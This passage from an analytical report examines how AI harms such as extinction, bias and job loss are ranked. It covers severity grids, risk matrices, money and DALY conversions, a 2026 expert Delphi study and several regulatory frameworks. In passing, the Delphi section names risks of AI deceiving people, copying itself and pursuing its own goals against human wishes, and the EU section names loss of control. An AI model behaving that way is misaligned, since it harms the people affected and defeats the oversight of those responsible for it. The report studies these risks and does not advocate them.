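The column for discrimination contains no numbers, and its matches are even odder. Hoffmann and Frase cite the two Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which an algorithmic system played a part and 346 people died. On the grid, that harm would count as severe, the same level as apartheid-like conditions. Apartheid in South Africa governed the lives of tens of millions of people for more than four decades, and few people would call the two equally bad. Saeri and colleagues concede that their anchors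 "might not be equivalent". For example, they say a permanent authoritarian regime might belong with more than 100 million deaths instead of 1 million. They think agreeing on a better scale would require a separate Delphi study.

Because they had no numbers for discrimination, some experts converted it into deaths or dollars. One described a formula that overestimates kidney function in certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. The expert suggested that dozens to hundreds might die each year as a result. The harm might be rated minor or substantial as unequal treatment, but a hundred deaths would make it severe. The number of deaths also depends on what the formula would replace. It may cause many deaths if it replaces an accurate blood test, but the same patients may not have insurance that covers the test.

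Another expert expected unintentional bias in hiring, insurance and lending to cost more than $2 billion a year, and doubted that practical measures could keep the harm from discrimination below $20 billion a year. Over the study's five years, these figures total $10 billion and $100 billion, which match the thresholds on either side of the grid's gap. The expert may have worked backward from the financial column instead of estimating the damage from discrimination.

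The rule about using the highest level can keep bias from affecting the rating. Suppose a faulty fraud detector forces 20,000 families to repay $30,000 each. The total is $600 million, so the harm is rated severe. If most of the families are immigrants because the system singles them out, that is also widespread discrimination. But widespread discrimination is rated only substantial, so the detector gets the same rating as one that made the same errors at random.

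### Why averaging the levels misleads

The numbers 1 to 5 give the order of the levels and say nothing about the distance between them. Levels 2, 3 and 4 each cover a hundredfold range of financial loss, so moving up a level means multiplying the harm by about 100. Saeri and colleagues nevertheless report a mean severity for each risk, as if the levels were evenly spaced. Take two imaginary risks:

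- Risk A is certain to cause a level 3 harm. Its mean is 3, and it kills between 1 and 99 people.
- Risk B has an even chance of causing a level 1 or a level 5 harm. Its mean is (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 5) = 3, and its expected deaths are more than 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000.

B's expected death toll is at least 5,000 times A's, and it is 4 billion if B's bad outcome is extinction. Ranking by mean level can even reverse the order. An accident certain to kill 200 people is a level 4 harm with a mean of 4, so it would rank above B. The means also depend on an arbitrary choice of labels. Labelling the top level 50 instead of 5 would keep the levels in the same order but raise B's mean from 3 to 25.5, while A's would stay at 3.

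Saeri and colleagues' full results are more informative than their averages because they show how the experts spread their points, including the chance the experts gave to catastrophe. Three risks tied for the highest mean, but that chance ranged from 16.6 to 21.5 per cent among them.

Many organisations lose more information by also sorting probability into levels. They use a risk matrix, a table with likelihood along one side, severity along the other, and a rating such as low, medium or high in each cell. In a 2008 mathematical analysis, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Very different risks can land in the same cell, and a smaller risk can receive a higher rating than a larger one.

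A two-by-two matrix is enough to show the second kind of error. Suppose probabilities above 50 per cent and losses above $50 million count as high. A risk with one high score rates as medium, and a risk with none rates as low.

- A 60 per cent chance of losing $10 million rates as medium. The expected loss is $6 million.
- A 40 per cent chance of losing $35 million rates as low. The expected loss is $14 million.

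Cox showed that when the more frequent harms are also the less severe ones, a matrix can do worse than choosing at random. Harms from AI tend to follow this pattern. Biased decisions are common and each one affects few people, whereas extinction has never happened and would kill everyone. A government that put all these harms in a standard matrix would have little reason to trust the resulting ranking. The Delphi study avoids part of the problem because its experts gave probabilities as numbers and used levels only for severity.

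Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists 24 problems with risk matrices and recommends replacing them with fully quantitative methods. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, includes simplicity, consistency and transparency among the strengths of a matrix, provided that each output has a clear meaning, preferably a quantitative one. EFSA's more favorable view seems right for screening AI harms. A matrix can separate a $10,000 loss from a national disaster, and it makes assessors consider rights and privacy as well as deaths. It is poor at ranking the worst risks, because they cluster in the top two levels. Fully quantitative methods, however, would require a unit for discrimination, and no such unit is generally accepted.

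### Using only the order

One way to avoid false precision is to ask people only which harms are worse, not by how much. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) designed an index on this principle in *AI Harmonics*. They used 816 annotations that experts made in March and April 2024 for AIAAC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies. Each annotation recorded a category of harm, such as physical or financial, and the group that suffered it.

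Vei and colleagues ranked nine groups by how serious it is when AI harms them. Artists were at the bottom with a rank of 1, workers were in the middle at 5, and the general public was at the top at 9. For each category of harm they calculated the share of annotations that fell on each group. They then drew a curve with the cumulative share along the bottom and the rank, as a fraction of nine, up the side. The area under the curve is the index, which lies between 0 and 1. With nine groups it reduces to a short formula:

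index = (average rank − 0.5) ÷ 9

Political and economic harm scored highest at 0.85, which corresponds to an average rank of about 8. Physical and psychological harm both scored 0.73, human rights and civil liberties scored 0.67, and financial and business harm scored lowest at 0.51. The order of the categories hardly changed when Vei and colleagues swapped up to five pairs of neighbouring groups or randomly deleted a fifth of the annotations.

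Larger disagreements about how to order the groups can change the scores a great deal. When the researchers tried the most and least favourable orderings, the scores for political and economic harm and for physical harm each ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. They describe their own ordering as illustrative and invite users to supply another. But people who disagree about AI harms may well also disagree about whether harm to workers is worse than harm to government, and they would then get different scores from the index.

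More seriously, the ranking depends on who is harmed, not on what happens to them. An artist's death would count for less than a nuisance to the general public. The index uses shares, so a category with ten incidents can outrank one with ten thousand. It also averages ranks, which an ordinal method should avoid. A category has an average rank of 5 and an index of 0.5 whether all its harms fall on workers or half fall on artists and half on the general public. Because the method needs records of past incidents, it cannot be applied to extinction.

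### Converting everything to money or healthy years

Money is the most developed alternative. Amounts of money can be added, multiplied by probabilities and compared, and there is no top level that groups harms of very different sizes together. Money also makes the exchange rate between harms explicit, so the many people who will object to it can see what it is. Long-serving workers who lost their jobs in the Pennsylvania study earned about 25 per cent less in the long term. For someone on $50,000 a year, that is $12,500 annually, or $250,000 over 20 years if later losses count as much as earlier ones. At $14.2 million per death, the losses of about 57 such workers equal one death.

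The value of a statistical life has limits, though. The US Department of Transportation derives it from what people will pay to avoid risks much smaller than extinction. Multiplying the department's $14.2 million by 8 billion people gives about $114,000 trillion, roughly a thousand years of the world's economic output, which nobody could pay. The value per life also depends on income. The department has raised it from $9.1 million in 2012 partly because Americans have become richer, and the same method would put a lower value on lives in poor countries.

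Regulators can change the value they place on a life for other reasons. In 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to value a child's life at twice an adult's, up to about $26 million. It dropped the policy in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. This halved the weight of a child's death in the calculation, although the harm was the same.

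Health economists often use the disability-adjusted life year (DALY) instead. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost. If someone who would have lived to 80 in good health dies at 40, the loss is 40 DALYs. If an illness takes away a fifth of a person's health for ten years, the loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2 DALYs. Unlike the value of a statistical life, this unit gives a poor person's year the same weight as a rich person's. It can measure the harm to the kidney patients and to anyone killed in a catastrophe. But a biased loan refusal adds no DALYs unless it damages the applicant's health, and a lost career adds them only through effects such as depression or early death. DALYs therefore leave out most of what people object to in discrimination and job loss.

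Some harms can be compared without an exact exchange rate between them, which matters because some philosophers deny that a correct rate exists. An analyst can calculate the rate at which two harms would be equally bad, then check whether all the rates anyone would defend fall on the same side of it. Suppose one policy prevents a certain loss of $100 billion in wages, and another removes a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction. The second prevents 0.0001 × 8 billion = 800,000 expected deaths. The two policies prevent equal harm if a death is as bad as a loss of $125,000, and the department's value for a death is more than 100 times higher. On those assumptions, the second policy prevents more harm whether a life is valued at $5 million or $15 million, though the probability of extinction is much harder to settle than the value of a life.

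The same test is less decisive for discrimination. If one policy prevents 100 deaths and another prevents 100,000 discriminatory refusals of credit, the policies do equal good if 1,000 refusals are as bad as one death. Reasonable people might put that number much higher or lower. An honest assessment would then report the deaths and refusals separately and show how the ranking changes with that number.

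### Harms that no single incident contains

All these methods need a total to measure, but the best-known collections of AI harms record incidents one at a time. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which also grew out of Mylius's scales, applies them to the AI Incident Database and now has 13 categories, including psychological harm. According to the tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*, a language model now rates each incident from negligible to catastrophic, and it agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. But the scale "does not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events", with labour displacement given as an example.

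Suppose a million employers each use AI to replace one worker, and each worker loses $100,000. Each case is a minor financial harm, at level 2, but the losses total $100 billion, which is level 5. Rating each case more accurately would not capture this larger harm, because no incident report contains the total.

Most of the cases would never enter the database anyway, because it depends on reports that people submit, and a single redundancy rarely makes the news. CSET's definition also requires that the harm would not have happened without the AI system, which is hard to establish when an employer may be using AI as an excuse for cuts it already wanted to make. If a company stops recruiting junior staff, the young people it would have hired don't know they have lost anything.

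Environmental damage builds up in the same way. An earlier version of the figures in the AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Severity* showed only one incident with direct environmental damage above the negligible level. Bias is an intermediate case. A single refusal looks unremarkable, but once an auditor or journalist has compared thousands of decisions, the pattern can enter the database as one incident, as the Dutch scandal did.

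Counting incidents doesn't solve the problem either. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* points out that incident counts mix together how readily people report harm, how widely they use AI and how often a given amount of use does damage. A rise in reported discrimination might mean only that more journalists are looking for it. Measuring job loss requires payroll or tax records that follow large numbers of workers, like those used in the Pennsylvania study, and a comparison group to show what the workers would have earned without AI. An analyst could enter the resulting total in the grid's financial column, but a different comparison group could easily move it by a whole level.

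## What do experts say when asked to rank AI risks?

Researchers who can't measure AI harms in a common unit can still ask experts to judge them. Saeri and colleagues at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland did this in a Delphi study published in June 2026. On average, the 272 experts gave 18 of the 24 AI risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. They also thought that, if governments and companies took practical precautions, AI would be more likely to cause a catastrophe through inequality and unemployment than by pursuing its own goals. But the study counted anything from $100 billion in losses to human extinction as a catastrophe, and the order of the risks depends on the measure used.

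### How the study worked

A Delphi study keeps answers anonymous so that the most senior or confident members of a group don't sway the rest. Saeri and colleagues ran one in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. In the later rounds, the experts saw charts of the earlier ratings, one another's comments and AI-written summaries of those comments. Their forms already contained their previous answers, which they could leave unchanged.

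This procedure can clear up misunderstandings and raise arguments that people had missed. One expert revised their ratings for the race between AI developers after other people's comments suggested that it could be an underlying cause of quite severe harms. Others read the feedback and kept their ratings. The researchers didn't require agreement about severity, so the published figures are averages of answers that may differ widely. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

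To qualify, people needed either two years in a relevant job, for example at an AI laboratory or a think tank, or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They came from 37 countries, but 79 per cent were from Europe or North America. Nearly half of those who described their employer worked at universities, and nine worked for companies that build the most advanced AI. Each person rated only the risks they claimed to know about, on average eight of the 24. The number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

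For each risk, the experts spread their 100 points over the five levels of severity once under each of two scenarios. In "business as usual", nobody adds new precautions specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", governments and organisations make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

### What the experts thought of the three harms

Experts gave AI with dangerous capabilities the highest chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual, at 21.5 per cent on average. These capabilities include deceiving people, helping to develop weapons and spreading copies of itself, and they could do mass harm through misuse, accident or the system's own goals. The deliberate use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21.0 per cent. AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes, usually called misalignment, was at about 17 per cent. Any of these could conceivably end in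 extinction, but the researchers did not list extinction as a risk or ask how likely it was.

When the experts imagined precautions, mean severity fell for every risk. All 24 risks still had at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, but only five stayed above 10 per cent. The two bias risks were not among those five, so their figures lie between 5 and 10 per cent.

| Harm | Closest risks in the study | Experts who claimed expertise | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030, with pragmatic mitigations |
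|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 12% |
| Existential risk | Misalignment | 125 | 9% |
| Job loss | Inequality and unemployment | 66 | 11% |
| Bias | Unfair discrimination | 100 | 5–10% |
| Bias | Unequal performance across groups | 89 | 5–10% |

Inequality and unemployment ranked above misalignment partly because the experts thought precautions would help a lot with misalignment, lowering its figure by about eight points. Inequality seemed harder to reduce. One expert called it "deeply entrenched in economic and social systems".

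But the gap between 11 and 9 per cent is small, and a different group of experts could easily have reversed it. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the five most severe risks under business as usual are 9 to 13 points wide. The experts also had different precautions in mind, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short. One expert on misalignment assumed that governance measures would force laboratories to improve their security and that AI progress would slow down. An expert on discrimination assumed bias audits, more diverse training data and human oversight, while one who rated the concentration of power complained that pragmatic measures target safety and do not address competition. If the experts assumed tougher policies for misalignment than for unemployment, the final ranking partly reflects those assumptions.

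The two catastrophes may also differ greatly in size. One expert called the question about job loss "severely flawed" because it would count a million software engineers being out of work for a year as a catastrophe, even in a future that was good for society overall. An 11 per cent chance of losing $100 billion is equivalent to about 800 expected deaths, at the value per death that American transport officials use.

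If one in every hundred misalignment catastrophes were an extinction, a 9 per cent chance of catastrophe would include a 0.09 × 0.01 = 0.0009 chance that all 8 billion people die, or 7.2 million expected deaths. Misalignment would then be thousands of times worse than the other risk, despite its lower percentage. The one-in-a-hundred figure is invented, and the experts' ratings can't show whether it is too high or too low, but any serious comparison of these two risks needs an estimate of how many catastrophes would be extinctions.

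The discrimination category was just as broad. One expert, thinking of biased systems for hiring, credit, insurance, healthcare and criminal justice, expected substantial or severe harm and put the chance of catastrophe at zero. Another included governments that choose AI systems in order to discriminate, cited China's treatment of the Uyghurs, and considered the harm already severe. Averaging such answers combines estimates for carelessly designed software with estimates that also cover deliberate persecution.

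The researchers also asked who is most exposed to each risk and who should deal with it. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts typically gave users and other people affected by AI a 4 or 5 for vulnerability, but gave affected people only a 2 or 3 for responsibility. They placed most of the responsibility on governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. One expert pointed out that when a biased system denies someone a loan, the system's user is the bank, not the applicant. Job loss divided opinion more. One expert argued that chatbot makers have no more duty to protect call-centre workers than solar-cell makers have to protect coal miners, and that the duty belongs to the employers who adopt the technology. These answers didn't affect the severity ratings, so a risk doesn't rank higher when the people exposed to it have little power to prevent it.

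### How the order changes with the measure

Saeri and colleagues emphasise mean severity on the scale from 1 to 5. Dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks tied for first place at 3.49, followed by the concentration of power at 3.47 and false information at 3.44. Only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. Misalignment ranked below false information, outside the top five. However, it ranks above false information by chance of causing a catastrophe, at about 17 per cent compared with 12.8 per cent.

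For example, the expert who thought discrimination could not be catastrophic gave it a 70 per cent chance of substantial harm (level 3) and a 30 per cent chance of severe harm (level 4). The mean is (0.7 × 3) + (0.3 × 4) = 3.3, not far below the top risks. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* also plots the combined chance of substantial, severe and catastrophic harm. By this expert's figures, that chance is 100 per cent, while the chance of catastrophe is zero. A government relying on these figures would put discrimination first if it wanted to prevent near-certain harm, but last if it wanted to prevent disasters.

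All the experts, whatever their field, also chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen most often, by 26.8 per cent of experts, followed by the concentration of power (23.5), large-scale disinformation and surveillance (22.1), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6 each). If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by about 12.5 per cent, so even the most popular choice had only about twice its random share. Competition between developers was joint first for severity but wasn't among the top five concerns. Overreliance (trusting or depending on AI too much) was eighth for concern but only 20th for severity.

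Part of the difference arises because only people who claimed expertise in overreliance rated its severity. But the experts' written reasons suggest that they also applied criteria that the severity scale left out, such as reversibility, present harm and neglect. One chose overreliance because it develops silently and is extremely difficult to reverse, and deliberately passed over more preventable problems such as data leaks. Another chose unequal performance because biased systems already influence court decisions and organ allocation. A third chose the loss of human agency because they expected other people to neglect it.

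The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), which publicized the study, gives yet another ranking. It quotes one of the researchers, Michael Noetel, as saying that the experts' top priorities were cyberattacks, weapons development, competitive pressures and governance failure. Governance failure is not in the top five for severity or concern, and the list omits dangerous capabilities, which the experts gave the highest chance of causing a catastrophe. Anyone who cites the study to support a priority should therefore say which measure they are using.

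### How much weight the percentages can bear

The percentages can't be added together, because the categories overlap. Adding them for the 18 risks at 10 per cent or more would give at least 180 per cent, which can't be a probability. If AI helped someone to make a biological weapon, the deaths could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If a developer had released the model too early to beat a rival, and no regulator had stopped it, the same deaths could also count under competition and governance failure. Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, quotes the researcher Peter Slattery, who describes competition as "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". Because the ranking lists causes like this alongside their effects, it doesn't show which harm is worst.

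The experts never estimated the chance that at least one of the catastrophes would happen, and their estimates for individual risks are consistent with very different answers. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent (1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup> ≈ 0.85). If all the categories described the same possible disaster, the chance could be as low as 21.5 per cent, the highest estimate for any single risk.

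An average can also conceal what individual experts believe. If a hundred experts each give a catastrophe a 20 per cent chance, the average is the same as if 20 were certain it would happen and 80 ruled it out. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed about severity most sharply over how many points to give catastrophe. Some thought that one was already under way. In comments on both cyberattacks and scams, experts put the damage above $20 billion a year, which would reach the $100 billion threshold within five years. The expert commenting on cyberattacks compared them to earthquakes, which do great damage but don't prevent a well-prepared society from recovering. An expert who reasons like this can consider a catastrophe very likely without thinking that humanity's survival is in doubt.

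It is also unclear how much of the harm AI would have to cause. One expert asked whether to estimate the total harm or only the difference from a world without AI, and another listed environmental damage as a top concern while acknowledging that it was already severe. This ambiguity could distort the ranking, because without AI there would still be plenty of scams, discrimination and unemployment, but no misaligned AI. Experts who estimated total harm would therefore have made these familiar problems look too serious as AI risks compared with misalignment.

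The people who took part may also worry about AI more than other experts do. The researchers invited 826 people through the two recruitment channels they could track, and 163 of them completed the survey. Other participants volunteered. This could distort the order of the risks, because a different group rated each one and people may be especially worried about the problem they have chosen to study. The order would stay the same if everyone overestimated the danger by the same factor. The entry rules also favoured specialists in AI risk. A labour economist who had not worked in that field would probably not have qualified, even though they might know more about unemployment than many of the 66 experts who claimed expertise in it.

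The ranking also leaves out tractability. The researchers didn't ask how well any particular remedy would work or what it would cost, so the ranking can't show where money would do the most good. MIT's *Severity Rankings* offers a hint, since it orders the risks by how much pragmatic mitigations reduce their mean severity. But the reductions are all similar, between 0.36 and 0.53 of a level, and a risk that starts higher has more room to fall.

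The chance of catastrophe varies more. Experts expected precautions to cut the figure for competition between developers by more than half, from 16.6 to 7 per cent, but the figure for the concentration of power by only about two-fifths, from 18 to 11 per cent. One expert thought a little coordination would do much to counter competition. Developers could, for example, police one another through a jointly owned insurance company. The estimates are only expert expectations about the effect of an unspecified set of policies.

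MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most established risk-management frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and require action. This is convincing if the catastrophe is a million deaths, since no regulator would license a nuclear reactor with those odds. It is less convincing if the catastrophe is $100 billion in lost income, because an ordinary recession in a large economy can cost more than that, and governments live with a higher chance of recession than one in ten. A regulator would need to know how much of each of the experts' percentages comes from deaths and how much from financial losses, but the experts gave only one combined rating.

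### Forecasting tournaments and other surveys

Forecasters have given much lower estimates than the Delphi panel. The best-known exercise is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which Ezra Karger and colleagues described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). Specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, tried to persuade one another over several months. Saeri and colleagues report that the tournament's estimates for a catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. The higher figure is about a sixtieth of the 21.5 per cent the Delphi panel gave to dangerous capabilities.

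Much of this gap probably comes from how the two studies defined a catastrophe. In the tournament, it had to kill about 800 million people, a tenth of humanity, whereas in the Delphi study a million deaths or a large enough financial loss qualified. The tournament also ended shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so its participants had not seen the rapid progress that followed.

Estimates also depend on who takes part. Everyone in the tournament used the same definitions, but the AI specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3 per cent, while the superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent. The specialists may understand the technology better, or they may have chosen their field because they were already worried. Superforecasters have proved themselves mostly on questions settled within a few years, which is weak evidence about their accuracy on extinction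 by 2100. The comparison gives reason to suspect that the Delphi percentages are too high, but it can't show by how much.

Saeri and colleagues reply that their results are broadly within an order of magnitude of those from forecasting platforms. That is a loose standard, since a forecast of 2 per cent is within an order of magnitude of 20 per cent. They cite a Metaculus question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. The thresholds in the Delphi study are 1 million deaths and $100 billion, so agreement between the two would be hard to interpret.

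Other surveys ask how worried people are about each harm, which can produce a different ranking from asking how likely it is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The researchers judged how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. About 86 per cent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71 per cent said the same about AI making economic inequality worse. Their median estimate of the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad was 5 per cent. These answers are compatible because the share of people worried about a harm doesn't measure how bad it is. Nearly everyone can be concerned about a harm that is almost certain, even though a 5 per cent chance of extinction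 represents far more expected deaths.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* compares AI with other dangers, such as war and extreme weather. More than 1,300 experts rated how severe each risk would be over two years and over ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk. This entry combines every kind of harm from AI, so its rank can't show whether respondents were thinking of bias or of extinction. The report lists unemployment separately, whatever its cause.

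The rise does show that a ranking can depend strongly on the period it covers. The Delphi study covered only the years up to 2030, which favours harms that have already begun. An expert who expected AI to escape human control in 2035 would have had to give misalignment a low rating, even if they considered it the greatest danger.

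## How do laws and governments compare AI harms?

Unlike a survey, a law or an official assessment has to end in a decision, such as whether a developer must take precautions or which disasters a government should prepare for. Five official instruments are used to make such decisions with some or all of the usual criteria of gravity, scale, reversibility and probability, but none ranks extinction, bias and job loss against one another. They are a European Union law, a European Union code of practice, the Council of Europe's method for assessing harm to human rights, Canada's system for scoring its own automated decisions, and Britain's register of national risks.

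### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates most AI according to what people use it for. It bans some uses and sets strict rules for "high-risk" ones, many of which Annex III lists under eight headings, including education, employment and law enforcement. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their data for bias and make human oversight possible.

Under Article 7 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can add a use to the Act's list of high-risk uses if the use falls under an existing heading and threatens health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as the uses already listed. This test compares new uses with old ones and sets no minimum severity in deaths or money, so the Commission's decisions depend on what lawmakers originally put on the list.

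Article 7 lists eleven criteria that the Commission must consider in this comparison. They include how intense the harm could be, how many people it could affect and whether the use has already caused harm. Others concern fairness and consent, such as whether the harm would fall disproportionately on one group, whether people can realistically opt out, and whether they are in a weaker position than the organisation using the system. The Commission must also consider the benefits. The criteria have no weights, so the Commission makes the final judgement.

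One criterion is how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome. Under the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya publishes, outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible". A developer therefore can't dismiss a discriminatory job rejection as trivial on the grounds that the employer could invite the applicant back the next day. But the rule makes reversibility a poor way to distinguish between uses being considered for the list. A use must threaten health, safety or rights to qualify, so the harm from nearly every serious candidate will count as hard to reverse.

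The duties for high-risk uses do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, postponed them from 2 August 2026. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The regulation also makes it easier to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes. An auditor can't compare a system's errors across ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to each group.

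A separate part of the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to assess "systemic risks". A systemic risk must be specific to these models' high-impact capabilities and able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act as adopted presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations.

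The duties for general-purpose models, which include dealing with systemic risks, have applied since 2 August 2025, while makers of hiring software have until December 2027 to meet theirs. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, attributed the changes to "implementation challenges" and did not mention severity, so the later date doesn't show that lawmakers consider bias less urgent.

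### The EU Code of Practice

The legal definition of systemic risk is broad, so developers need a more detailed test. A code of practice from July 2025 provides one. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the Act. The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), treats the parts of the legal definition as essential characteristics of a systemic risk and adds six that may contribute:

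- The risk grows as models become more capable.
- It grows as more people and businesses use the model.
- It can materialise faster than anyone can respond.
- It can set off other systemic risks.
- It is difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

These six characteristics have no scores, and a risk doesn't need all of them. According to CSET, every signatory must assess four risks regardless of these characteristics: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives major accidents and harm to democratic processes as examples.

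Developers go through the process for each major decision, such as releasing a model or starting a large training run. They estimate how likely and how severe each risk is and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and assess it again. Because every risk has to be acceptable, a developer never needs to decide whether a cyberattack is worse than a loss of control.

Bias may not meet even the first essential condition. A simple program that scores CVs can discriminate, so the harm is not specific to the most capable models. Mass job loss fits the definition better, because more capable models can do more kinds of work, they could spread quickly through the companies that build on them, and the damage to society could take years to repair. But job loss isn't on the mandatory list, so a signatory has to assess it only if the signatory has identified it as a systemic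 risk.

### The Council of Europe's HUDERIA

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a method called the *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), which starts from the people an AI system might affect. Member governments approved the main part in February 2025 and supporting materials a year later. Public bodies and companies can use it voluntarily for any AI system. The method bases severity on scale, scope and reversibility, the three features in the UN Guiding Principles, and treats probability separately. "Scale" again means gravity, and "scope" covers how long the effects last as well as how many people they reach.

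A team first identifies which rights a system could affect, and whose. It rates the four variables for each harm and each group, then decides whether the system needs further study. If the risks look insignificant or unlikely, the process can stop there. If they look serious, the team may consult the people affected, examine the harms in more depth and draw up a plan to reduce them.

Before that, the team considers what the Council of Europe calls "zero questions". Would an existing process solve the problem better? Is the data good enough? Would the effects be fair across groups? The team may abandon the project because of the answers, or because it finds that the system is incompatible with human rights.

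HUDERIA has no fixed formula for combining the four variables. The Council of Europe suggests that a method should be able to recognise both grave harm to a few people and slight harm to many, but it leaves the choice of method to the authorities or the project team. That choice can decide the result. Suppose a team rates each variable from 1 to 4, with 4 the most worrying:

- A diagnostic tool could kill a few patients but probably won't. It gets 4 for gravity, 1 for scope, 4 for irreversibility and 1 for probability, an average of 2.5.
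- A chatbot gives millions of people slightly wrong advice about benefits. It gets 1, 4, 2 and 4, an average of 2.75.

Averaging ranks the chatbot first, while a rule that prioritizes any risk of death ranks the diagnostic tool first. HUDERIA permits both rules, so two competent teams can follow it and reach opposite conclusions.

### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada leaves less to discretion by scoring automated decision systems. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a federal department must complete a questionnaire and publish the results before using such a system. Answers add points for possible effects on people's rights, health and economic interests and on ecosystems. The total, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system at one of four levels, each with its own requirements.

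| Level | Score | Typical impact | Who makes the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none, reversible and brief | The system may | Nobody |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | The system may | Nobody |
| III | 51–75% | High, difficult to reverse and ongoing | A human | The head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A human | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

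The Government of Canada (2025) requires outside review of systems at level II and above, by at least one expert at levels II and III. Higher levels also require more staff training and contingency plans. At the low end of the scale, one completed Government of Canada assessment required a plain-language explanation of how the system worked, but no training, contingency plan or approval.

An irreversible decision isn't always scored at level IV, although the descriptions in the table suggest it belongs there. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the level also depends on the context and the risks of the data, as well as on duration and reversibility. A department can score high on irreversibility and still end up at level II if its other answers earn few points.

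Precautions can also lower the level. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the points available for mitigation, the tool deducts 15 per cent from the system's impact score. A score of 54 per cent then falls to about 46 per cent, which moves the system from level III to level II. A human no longer has to make the final decision, even though the possible harm to each person may be just as severe and hard to undo.

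### The UK's National Risk Register

Britain's register compares a far wider range of dangers, with 95 risks in the latest edition, from July 2026, including pandemics, floods and terrorist attacks. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that for each risk, officials score a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They estimate its chance of happening within five years, or two years for malicious acts.

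Officials also assess the impact on human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. They score each of these seven impacts from 0 to 5 for the scope, scale and duration of the harm, then combine the scores into one impact score. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) gives some of the thresholds.

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
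|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The 2026 edition appears to use the same scale. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a new "moderate" risk, a cyberattack on data centres, as causing up to 200 deaths and costing hundreds of millions of pounds.

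Like the grid in the Delphi study, this table implies a price per death. The price is about £1 million at level 1 (£1 million ÷ 1 death) and about £10 million at level 5 (£10 billion ÷ 1,000 deaths). A death therefore counts for more in a large disaster than in a small one, whereas in the Delphi grid it counts for less. The table's top level is as open-ended as the Delphi grid's, since 1,001 deaths and the death of everyone in Britain both score 5.

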